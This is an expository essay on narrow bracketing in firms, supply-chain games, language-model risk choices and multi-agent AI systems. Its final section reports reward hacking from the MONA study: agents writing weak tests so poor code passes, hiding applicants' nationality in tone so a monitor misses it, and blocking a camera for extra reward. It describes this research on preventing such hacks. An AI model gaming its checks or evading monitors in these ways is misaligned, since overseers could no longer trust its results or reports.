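Departments also affect one another when they use the same staff, machines or money. The main remedy is for head office to set a price on each shared resource and let departments decide separately how much to use at that price.

Suppose a firm has five lorries. For the delivery department, the first lorry is worth £90 a day, and further ones are worth £70, £50, £30 and £10. For the repairs department, the first is worth £80, and further ones £60, £40 and £20. If lorries are free and the delivery department chooses first, it takes all five, which are worth £250 to it. Head office can do better by trying different prices:

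| Daily price of a lorry | Delivery wants | Repairs wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| £65 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| £45 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

When head office charges nothing for lorries, the departments want too many, so it raises the price. At £65 a lorry they leave two idle, so it lowers the price. At £45 they want exactly five, which are worth £210 to delivery and £140 to repairs, or £350 in all.

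No other division of the lorries could be worth more. At £45 a lorry, delivery is left with £75 after paying for its lorries and repairs is left with £50, and neither could have got more by taking a different number. So the total value of any plan, minus £45 for each lorry it uses, is at most £125. A plan that uses five lorries or fewer is therefore worth at most £125 + 5 × £45 = £350.

Each department could tell from the price what a lorry was worth elsewhere in the firm, without needing to know anything about the other department. Robert's price per life does the same for the wards of his hospital. The charge can be a bookkeeping entry, and it doesn't depend on what the firm originally paid. McKean likewise argues that the real cost of trucks a firm already owns is their value in the best alternative use.

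Hitch had proposed a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. Marshall (1953) proved a simple case of the theorem behind the rule in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*. The note refers readers to Kenneth Arrow's work in welfare economics, which studies when separate choices at common prices use resources efficiently.

In 1960 the mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe turned the idea into a method for solving large linear problems, in which costs, output and the use of resources all rise in proportion to activity. Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition works as follows:

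1. Head office announces a trial price for each shared resource.
2. Each department finds its best plan at those prices, within its own limits. It reports only what the plan is worth and how much of each shared resource it uses.
3. Head office finds the best mixture of all the plans received so far that stays within the total supply. This calculation also gives new prices, equal to what one more unit of each resource would add.
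4. The departments plan again at the new prices. They stop when nobody can offer a plan that would improve the mixture.

The result is the best plan for the whole organization, although head office never learns the details of any department's work. Head office still has to tell each department which mixture of plans to carry out. In a linear problem, a department may find several plans equally good at the final prices, and the shared resources may run short if it picks the wrong one.

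### Where prices fail

The lorry example works because each department can take one lorry more or less, and each extra lorry is worth less than the one before. Many projects are all or nothing. Suppose head office has four lorry-days to allocate between three projects in different departments:

- Project 1 needs three days and is worth £360, or £120 a day.
- Project 2 needs two days and is worth £220, or £110 a day.
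- Project 3 needs two days and is worth £200, or £100 a day.

The best choice is projects 2 and 3, which are worth £420 together, but no lorry price would lead the departments to choose just those two. Project 3 goes ahead only if a lorry costs £100 a day or less, and at that price the department with project 1 wants lorries too. At £115 a day only project 1 goes ahead, so the firm earns £360 and leaves a lorry idle for a day. Dantzig and Wolfe's method would give project 1 and half of project 2, which doesn't help if half a project is worth nothing. Head office has to compare whole combinations, which is easy with three projects but can become intractable with hundreds.

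Prices also fail when choices have to match. Suppose two teams, or two software agents working on parts of one program, must each choose a file format. Team 1 saves £3,000 by using format X, and team 2 saves £2,000 by using format Y. If the formats differ, the firm pays £10,000 to convert files.

| | Team 2 uses X | Team 2 uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 uses X | +£3,000 | −£5,000 |
| Team 1 uses Y | −£10,000 | +£2,000 |

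If each team picks the format that suits it, the firm loses £5,000. It would do better if both teams used the same format, whether X or Y. Adjusting prices until demand matches supply doesn't help, because any number of teams can use either format, so the price of both stays at zero. Head office could get both teams to choose X by charging £2,500 for using Y. But to set that charge, it must already know that the formats have to match and that X is the better one, so it might as well tell the teams to use X.

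A price can also leave out effects on other people. In McKean's example, a firm with its own delivery trucks could paint advertisements on them. The benefit goes to the sales department, so a delivery department that considers only its own costs might hire a carrier instead.

He also describes how the US Navy had begun to charge its units for clothing, printing and sea transport that it used to provide free. He thought soldiers who bought their own uniforms from an allowance would take sensible care of them. But if they had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might serve the military poorly.

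### What a team needs to communicate

If both teams have settled on format Y, neither should switch to X alone, even if it cares only about the firm's total. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their theory, a team is a group of people who share a goal but have different information and make different decisions. Its decisions are "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member could improve the team's result by changing her own decision alone. Radner proved that such decisions are the best possible when the team's payoff is a smooth function of the decisions with diminishing returns, but they aren't always the best, as the file format example shows.

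Team theory can also be used to work out which messages are worth their cost. Suppose two sales offices each receive one order a week. Each order is equally likely to be worth £10,000 or £4,000 in profit, whatever the other office receives. The factory can fill one order in normal hours, but filling two costs an extra £8,000 in overtime.

| Rule | Average weekly profit |
|---|---|
| Each office accepts every order | £6,000 |
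| Each office accepts only large orders | £8,000 |
| Office 1 accepts only large orders and tells office 2, which accepts a small order only if office 1 has refused one | £9,000 |

An office that brackets narrowly accepts every order, because each is profitable on its own. Giving both offices a better rule earns the firm another £2,000 a week, without communication between them. A weekly message from office 1 adds another £1,000, so it is worth sending only if it costs less than that. A reply from office 2 would add nothing, because the message already brings the firm to £9,000 a week, the most it could make if everyone knew everything.

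Someone therefore has to consider both offices together when choosing the rules, but the offices can then decide separately every week. A standing risk policy divides the work in the same way, except that in an organization the people who follow the rules may know things the rules' designer doesn't.

### The beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; final version published in 1989) tested how well people manage a supply chain when they share a goal but cannot discuss their decisions. Teams of four played the "beer game" as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week the retailer filled customers' orders and ordered more beer from the wholesaler, who ordered from the distributor, who ordered from the factory. Beer took at least three or four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owed but couldn't supply cost $1 a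 week. Everyone put $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost won it.

Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5. Only the retailer saw this. As stocks ran low, each player tended to order more than its own customer did. Orders peaked at 15 cases a week for the average retailer, 19 for the wholesaler, 27 for the distributor and 32 for the factory. When this beer arrived, the shortages turned into large surpluses.

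Sterman analysed 11 of 48 games, discarding others because of errors in the records. The 44 players included students and senior executives. The average team's costs were $2,028 over about 36 weeks, compared with a benchmark of $204.

The benchmark also comes from separate decisions, so this is weaker evidence that separate decisions are expensive than it looks. Sterman calculated the benchmark by simulating four managers who each followed a simple ordering rule and had no more information than the players. A central planner controlling all four positions could have beaten it by at most $204, whereas the players did $1,824 worse. Part of that $1,824 is due to hindsight, because Sterman chose the rule's settings that worked best for the actual pattern of demand, which the players didn't know in advance.

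Most of the trouble came from players undercounting the beer they had ordered but not yet received. The best ordering rule counts all of it. Sterman estimated from their orders that players counted about a third of it on average, and only five counted more than two thirds. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first one arrives.

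One factory manager completely ignored the beer he already had on order. Each week he ordered about two thirds of his shortfall, and he did this for three weeks before any of the beer arrived. His orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and he ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another factory manager faced even larger orders from his distributor but counted everything he had on order, and his own orders swung less than the distributor's. He also made his decisions separately, so deciding separately didn't by itself force players to make the swings worse.

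Ignoring one's own earlier orders resembles narrow bracketing across time, since the player orders to cover this week's shortage as if last week's order weren't coming. But players may also have misjudged how long orders took to arrive. Sterman's estimates imply that they aimed to have about eight cases on order, when even the original demand of four cases a week required sixteen. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, and both concern how each player managed their own orders more than the lack of a common plan.

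Uncertainty about customer demand doesn't explain the swings either. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persisted even when everyone knew the probability of each level of demand. Sterman's players nevertheless tended to blame the customers. When he asked them to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and some didn't believe him when he showed them the real figures.

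## Whether language models make the same error

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives language models a pair of decisions like Tversky and Kahneman's and counts how often they choose a dominated combination. But researchers have tested models on many single choices under risk. Their results show which models have preferences that would lead a narrow bracketer to choose dominated combinations, but not whether those models bracket narrowly.

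### A cheaper calculator

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. They label one "narrow framing". In its first version, a shopper is buying a $125 jacket and a $15 calculator, and can save $5 on the calculator by driving five minutes to another branch. In the second, the two prices are swapped, and the drive still saves $5 on the calculator. People are more willing to drive for the cheap calculator than for the expensive one.

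Each model answered 100 times. GPT-4 gave the human-like pair of answers 81 times, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave it every time. Bini and colleagues classed all of Claude 3 Opus's answers as neither rational nor human-like.

These answers can't reveal a dominated combination, because the prompt tells the model to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. Even if both happened to the same shopper, driving only for the cheap calculator would take five minutes and save $5, the same as driving only for the expensive one.

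### A gift and a gamble

Another question in the same study comes closer to testing bracketing. It also has two scenarios:

- You have just received $1,000. Choose a sure gain of $500, or an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing.
- You have just received $2,000. Choose a sure loss of $500, or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.

With the gift included, both scenarios offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who considers the total should therefore make the same choice in both. Llama 3 70B took the sure amount both times. In all 100 of their responses, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain in one scenario and gambled on the loss in the other. They chose as if the gift mentioned in the prompt didn't count.

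These three models took sure gains and gambled on losses, the pattern that leads people to choose A with D. This is not quite narrow bracketing, because a gift isn't a decision. If the models faced both choices at once and chose the same way, they would have an even chance of gaining or losing $500. The opposite choices would give the same odds, so the result would not be dominated. But if they still took the sure gain when it was only $490, they would end up $10 worse off than with the opposite choices.

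Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models with instructions. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational answers to questions about preferences by about four percentage points. A longer prompt added a procedure that began by listing every total the model could end up with, including existing wealth. This is close to an instruction to bracket broadly, but it worked no better than the short prompt. A summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points.

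The newer models in the study were about 23 points less likely than the older ones to answer these questions rationally. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the newer models more human-like. That trend did not continue in models trained to reason through a problem before answering.

### Reasoning models and expected value

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. One pair was an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. Each pair also appeared with the gains turned into losses. The study varied the order of the options, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether the model saw the odds or a list of past results.

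The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, and their choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect expected-value maximizer. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices often changed when the options switched places or when gains became losses. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference.

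A model that maximizes expected value, like a risk-neutral person, never chooses A with D, no matter how narrowly it brackets. A reasoning model could therefore get a perfect score on Tversky and Kahneman's problem and still bracket narrowly.

Three pairs of gambles are also too few to show that a model would maximize expected value everywhere. Ge and colleagues summarize each model's choices with a version of prospect theory. In their formula, a probability p of gaining x and otherwise nothing scores w(p) × x^σ, where

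w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Losses score the same with a minus sign. If σ and γ are both 1, the score is the expected value. The fitted figures for two reasoning models imply these certainty equivalents for B and D:

| Model | σ | γ | Value of B | Value of D | Choices by a narrow bracketer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | £2.35 | −£6.53 | A with D |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | £3.16 | −£8.23 | B with C |

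Both sets of figures lead to the higher average payoff in all three of the study's pairs. But applied to A, B, C and D, one set leads a narrow bracketer to the dominated combination and the other to the combination that dominates it. The study therefore doesn't rule out that GPT-5.1 would choose A with D, though this isn't a prediction that it would, because Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures.

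A model's choices also depend on how it learns about a gamble. When the researchers replaced the stated odds with 20 or 100 past results, all the leading commercial models moved away from expected value, and the conversational ones moved much further. A model that avoids dominated combinations when given the odds might therefore still choose them when it has to estimate the odds from past results.

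### Good choices from single menus

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each question was a choice between investments described by their average return and standard deviation, and the researchers asked every question in a new session. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation, all twelve models favoured it every time.

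Buchanan and Foster describe this as respect for stochastic dominance, but knowing each gamble's average and standard deviation isn't enough to tell whether one first-order dominates the other. The investment with the lower average may still have a better chance of a very large gain.

Even a perfect record on single menus would say nothing about combinations, since Rabin and Weizsäcker's narrow bracketers never make a dominated choice from a single menu either. The models' attitudes to risk are more informative. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve were risk-averse, and described their preferences with the score

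μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is now its standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Their estimates of β run from about 0.003 to 0.011. A chooser with this score becomes more averse to a given risk as its average payoff rises, so she doesn't have CARA preferences and narrow bracketing can hurt her.

Suppose β is 0.004, roughly the estimate for GPT-4o mini, and a model makes two decisions about separate investments of $100:

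- Decision 1: a sure gain of $14, or an even chance of losing $12 or gaining $48
- Decision 2: a sure loss of $1.70, or an even chance of losing $28 or gaining $32

In decision 1, the sure gain scores 13.22 and the gamble 13.10. In decision 2, the sure loss scores −1.71 and the gamble −1.62. A narrow bracketer therefore takes the sure gain in decision 1 and the gamble in decision 2, which together give an even chance of losing $14 or gaining $46. The opposite choices would have paid 30 cents more whatever the outcome. Whether GPT-4o mini would make this error depends on whether it considers the two decisions together, which the study didn't test.

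Buchanan and Foster also retrained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to be almost risk-neutral, and its choices matched the target closely. A developer might use this method to prevent dominated combinations of money gambles without changing how a model brackets. But the model would then ignore risk even when advising a client who dislikes it.

Consistent choices are no better evidence of broad bracketing. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its choices were more consistent with maximizing a utility function than those of human subjects. The logarithmic chooser would also do well on such a test, even though she loses £6.

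### An experiment that would tell

A better test would use payoffs that don't simply add, so that even a model that gets every separate choice right would do badly by bracketing narrowly. Suppose a clinic asks a model to order parts for as many complete test kits as possible. Each kit needs one swab and one vial. The clinic can have one box from each of two suppliers, at no cost:

- Supplier 1: a mixed box of 41 swabs and 41 vials, or a box of 97 swabs
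- Supplier 2: a mixed box of 38 swabs and 38 vials, or a box of 94 vials

On its own, a mixed box makes 41 or 38 kits and a box of one part makes none. A narrow bracketer therefore takes both mixed boxes, which make 79 kits. The box of swabs and the box of vials together make 94 kits and contain more of each part than the two mixed boxes, so the narrow bracketer's order is dominated. No chance is involved, so the model's attitude to risk can't explain the result.

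The experimenter would present the same boxes in three ways:

| Presentation | Narrow bracketer | Broad bracketer |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier per conversation, with no mention of the other | 79 kits | 79 kits |
| Both suppliers in one prompt, as two decisions | 79 kits | 94 kits |
| One joint menu of the four possible totals | 94 kits | 94 kits |

Only the second presentation distinguishes the two kinds of bracketing. The first checks that the model makes the expected choice when it is given only one supplier. The third checks that it understands the goal, since a model that can't pick 94 kits from a joint menu has a problem other than narrow bracketing. In the second, the prompt should state that the clinic will combine the boxes and should not tell the model to treat the decisions separately.

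A further check would be to change one menu at a time, which is the test set out in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021). If supplier 2 offered only mixed boxes, a broad bracketer would switch to supplier 1's mixed box, which a narrow bracketer would have chosen from the start.

A model that follows the greedy rule, counting what it has already chosen but not what comes later, would also take both mixed boxes. To distinguish it from a narrow bracketer, the experimenter could tell the model that the clinic already has 60 swabs and offer only supplier 2's boxes. A greedy model would take the 94 vials and make 60 kits, while a narrow bracketer would take the mixed box and make 38.

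Each test should use new numbers. Tversky and Kahneman's problem is famous, so a model may have learned the answer from its training data. Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of well-known gambles for this reason. Using many sets of numbers is also better than asking one question 100 times, because a model can answer one question the same way every time but answer a similar question differently.

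Each question should appear with the options in both orders. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, most of their models strongly favoured one position on the list, usually the first. The experimenter should also vary how much the model may write before choosing, because a model that must answer with a single letter cannot write out the totals. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

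The same design works for gambles if the prompt gives the model a curved utility function. An experimenter could ask the model to maximize the expected logarithm of a client's final wealth and offer it the logarithmic chooser's two decisions. Multiplying every sum, including the client's £100, by the same number produces a new version with the same trap, because choices under logarithmic utility depend only on proportions. If the multiplier is 3.7, for example, the client has £370 and the sure loss is £48.10.

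Results from one setting may not carry over to another. In the 2020 version of Ellis and Freeman's study, people classified as narrow bracketers outnumbered those classified as broad bracketers by 26 to 1 when investing in risky assets, but by only about 2.3 to 1 when buying fruit. Models may vary in the same way. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and o3, and suggests that they may have absorbed from language the human habit of choosing differently in different contexts. An experimenter should therefore test models on choices about medical supplies, investments and staff rotas before drawing a general conclusion.

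Two suppliers are also an easy case, with only four combinations to compare. A reasoning model might well find the best combination there and still bracket narrowly with ten suppliers and 1,024 combinations. Adding suppliers one at a time would show how many decisions the model can handle together.

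## AI agents that divide long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and choosing each step based on the last result. Many systems now split a long job among several agents and give each one only its own part. This resembles asking a model about one of the clinic's suppliers without mentioning the other. Even a model that would otherwise bracket broadly can't do so when it is given only one of the choices.

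### How a job gets divided

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design. A lead agent plans how to research the user's question and gives each of several subagents a subtask. Each subagent searches in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and returns a summary of its findings. The lead agent then writes the answer or starts more subagents.

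This lets the system handle more material than fits in one context window, and no agent could compare every combination of choices in a long job anyway. But dividing a job can hide the connections between its parts. Suppose a lead agent is organizing a conference and asks one subagent for the cheapest suitable venue and another for the cheapest suitable hotel. They find these options:

- Venue: the town hall for £4,000, or a riverside hall for £4,300
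- Hotel: one by the station for £6,000, or one beside the riverside hall for £6,200

Every combination except the two riverside options requires coaches, which cost £1,500. The subagents recommend the town hall and the station hotel, which cost £11,500 including coaches. The two riverside options would have cost £10,500 and spared the guests a journey.

The lead agent asked about prices without mentioning coaches, and neither subagent knew which part of town the other was considering. Each reported only its cheapest option, so the lead agent had just one combination to consider. If it had asked each subagent for two options with addresses, it could have compared the totals for four combinations.

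In Anthropic's system, the lead agent can't redirect subagents while they work, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has done in one record, but agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages.

### The nearer door

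Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning studied this problem long before language models. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. The hierarchical kind divides a task into subtasks and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each.

Thomas Dietterich explains one such method in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ values a subtask by adding two numbers:

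value of choosing a subtask = reward during the subtask + reward from completing the rest of the task.

In Dietterich's example, a taxi earns 20 for delivering a passenger and loses 1 for each action. Fetching the passenger takes two actions and delivering her takes eight more. Fetching her is therefore worth −2 + (20 − 8) = 10.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a policy. A policy is recursively optimal if it performs each subtask as well as possible, judged by that subtask alone, given its policies for any smaller subtasks inside it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same division of the task earns more reward overall. A hierarchically optimal policy may still earn less than the best possible policy, because the division can exclude the best one.

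The difference appears when a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, losing 1 point for every move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower one.

| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
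| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the first subtask is "leave the room", the robot leaves by the lower door and then takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Each policy is the best possible for its own subtask, so the result is recursively optimal, but the whole route is two moves longer than necessary. The robot gains nothing from the extra moves, so its combination of routes is dominated.

The task above these two can't correct the mistake. Its estimate of the six moves that will remain is accurate, but "leave the room" is a single option, so there is nothing to compare it with. A programmer could replace that option with two subtasks, one for each door, and let the robot learn which to use.

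Dietterich's other remedy gives each door a value, −2 for the upper and −6 for the lower. Leaving by the upper door then scores −6 and by the lower door −8, so the robot chooses correctly without considering the next room. These values work like the prices that head office puts on lorries. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that a programmer can also give the subtask the robot's destination as an input.

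The remedies have drawbacks. A policy that depends on the robot's destination is harder to reuse in other tasks than one for leaving the room by the nearest door, which works whatever the robot has to do next. Someone also has to find the right values for the doors. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed a method in 1995 that starts with guesses and revises them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. But it has to solve the divided problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the original problem.

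A badly defined subtask can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than making it take a longer route. Suppose the robot can also move back through the doors, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the goal from most positions, so the robot returns to the first room. The other subtask then sends it out again, and it keeps completing subtasks without reaching the goal.

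### Single agents and divided ones

Dividing a task can help a lot when its parts have little effect on one another. On its own research evaluation, Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed, while the multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents. Narrow bracketing does no harm here, because the members of one board don't affect who sits on another.

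However, Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the pieces of words that models process) as a chat, while its single agents use about four times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens.

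Kim and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of a single agent and four divided designs, testing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. In some divided designs an orchestrator directed the other agents, in some the agents talked directly to each other, and in the simplest they worked independently and the system then joined their answers. Every design had the same tools and maximum number of reasoning rounds.

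| Tasks | Single agent's score | Change with the worst divided design | Change with the best divided design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best design for financial analysis scored 63.1%. Across all the tasks and designs, dividing the work lowered performance by 0.3% on average. The divided designs also used between 58% and 515% more tokens than the single agent, so comparing scores alone may favour them.

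Records of individual runs help explain the contrast. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, a second could study company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A divided system gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two tasks didn't need their own agents, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

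Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model predicted the best design in 87% of held-out cases, though it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The results for software repair and computer administration are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as teams of agents grew. On application-building tasks, average token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens on average, and the total continued to rise.

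In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that developers should usually avoid dividing work between agents. His example is a request for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. Even if both have read the original request, they may choose visual styles that don't match, because neither can see the other's work. Yan recommended using a single agent that takes every step in order, with another model to condense its history when the task gets too long.

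Anthropic's view is closer to Yan's than its results might suggest. Anthropic says its design is a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, and that most coding is harder to divide than research.

### Which failures are dominated combinations

A system that divides a task can fail even if none of its choices combine badly. A failure counts as a dominated combination only if the same system, with the same resources, could have chosen a combination that was better on every measure. The conference plan and the robot's route through the lower door both meet this test.

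Anthropic describes a real case that comes close to a dominated result. Its lead agent originally gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Two subagents investigated the same current supply chains, while another studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021. If one of the first two had investigated something else, the answer would have covered more for the same number of tokens. Each of the two searches was reasonable by itself and added little only because the other subagent was doing the same work.

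The mismatched bird and background would also meet the test, since the subagents could have used either style throughout without extra work. In another version of Yan's example, a subagent misreads the request and builds a background for Super Mario Bros. That background would be wrong whatever the other subagent did, so the failure is a miscommunication, not narrow bracketing. Both versions are illustrations and don't show how often either problem occurs.

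In the Minecraft tasks, a developer could have gotten better results with fewer tokens by using one agent. But the experimenters had fixed the multi-agent design in advance, so the dominated choice was theirs. The agents may have done as well as that design allowed.

The largest collection of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures in more than 1,600 records from seven systems into 14 types. In an early version of the paper, 42% of failures came from how developers had specified the system, 37% came from agents working at cross purposes, and the rest involved checking the result.

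These percentages don't show how often agents choose dominated combinations, because the categories describe what went wrong and not what else the system could have done. Many of the failures are plain mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, attributes 11.8% of failures to agents disobeying the task's instructions and only 1.9% to agents ignoring what another agent had told them. *MASLab* (2025) examined one system because its results were unusual, and found that 57% of that system's failures on a mathematics test were format errors, in which it never produced a usable answer.

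Failures to check are harder to judge. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities in stages. In one case, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. Checking would have used more tokens, so a better result may not have been possible with the same number. In another case, one agent had the right view but gave it up after the others criticized it. Keeping it would have required nothing extra, but the system had no way to identify the right view, so giving it up wasn't a dominated choice.

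*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a single failure can also have several causes. The conference plan involves both a vague instruction and two narrow choices. An experimenter could separate these causes by running the same task twice with the same token budget, asking each subagent for its best option in the first run and its best two in the second. If the lead agent found the riverside pair only in the second run, the missing second options would explain the loss.

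Checking each subagent's work separately wouldn't catch this problem, because both recommendations correctly answer the questions the subagents received. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that interactions can cause failures that don't appear in any single component, so someone also has to check the whole system.

Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare these systems to organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are sophisticated. Cognition's experience partly supports this view. Ten months after his first article, Walden Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that improved models had made some divided systems practical, mainly those in which one agent makes all the changes and others advise it. A manager agent can also divide larger jobs among several copies of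 Devin. But Yan still considers it an unsolved problem how one copy can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

Yan also found that a narrow context can be useful. At Cognition, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, 58% of them severe. The review works best when the second agent starts without any of the first one's context. It then has less text to consider and is more likely to question assumptions that the first agent took from the user.

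### Training agents to be short-sighted

AI safety research offers a stronger case for narrowness. An agent reward hacks when it gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone, so an overseer who judges each step separately may see nothing wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prevent such hacks by training the agent to ignore the rewards from its later steps.

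The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

reward for a + expected rewards for later actions.

MONA replaces the second term, so the agent maximizes

reward for a + an overseer's approval of a.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. It serves the same purpose as the values Dietterich attached to the doors, and an overseer who knew where the goal was would approve of the upper door. The agent considers one action at a time and leaves any planning to the overseer, so it has no incentive to prepare a hack whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee.

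Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, thorough or not, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

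In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The data were biased, so the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" answer, while their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

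The third setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. The task ended once a camera detected a box going in. An agent with a long enough planning horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for twice the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

The designers wanted working programs, fair decisions and one box in the hole, and by those standards the MONA agents did better than agents that planned their steps together. Measured by training reward, however, MONA's choices look like narrow bracketing, because each agent could have earned more by planning that way.

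Whether the method works depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The hidden signals returned because a summary that revealed nationality led to better-scoring decisions. Dean and Lin's way of learning the doors' values also relies on the results of each choice, so it would have the same weakness if the reward were wrong.

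*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined approval that a model learns from examples. In the original team's released data, agents with ordinary training hacked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while agents with MONA and perfect approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs.

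This is weak evidence for learned approval, because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent had barely learned to push one box, so it had little chance to learn the hack. His approval model also learned to recognize hacking from examples, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize hacking.

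MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that looks for the expected tests and returns the stored answers. MONA may also reduce performance, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and see it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

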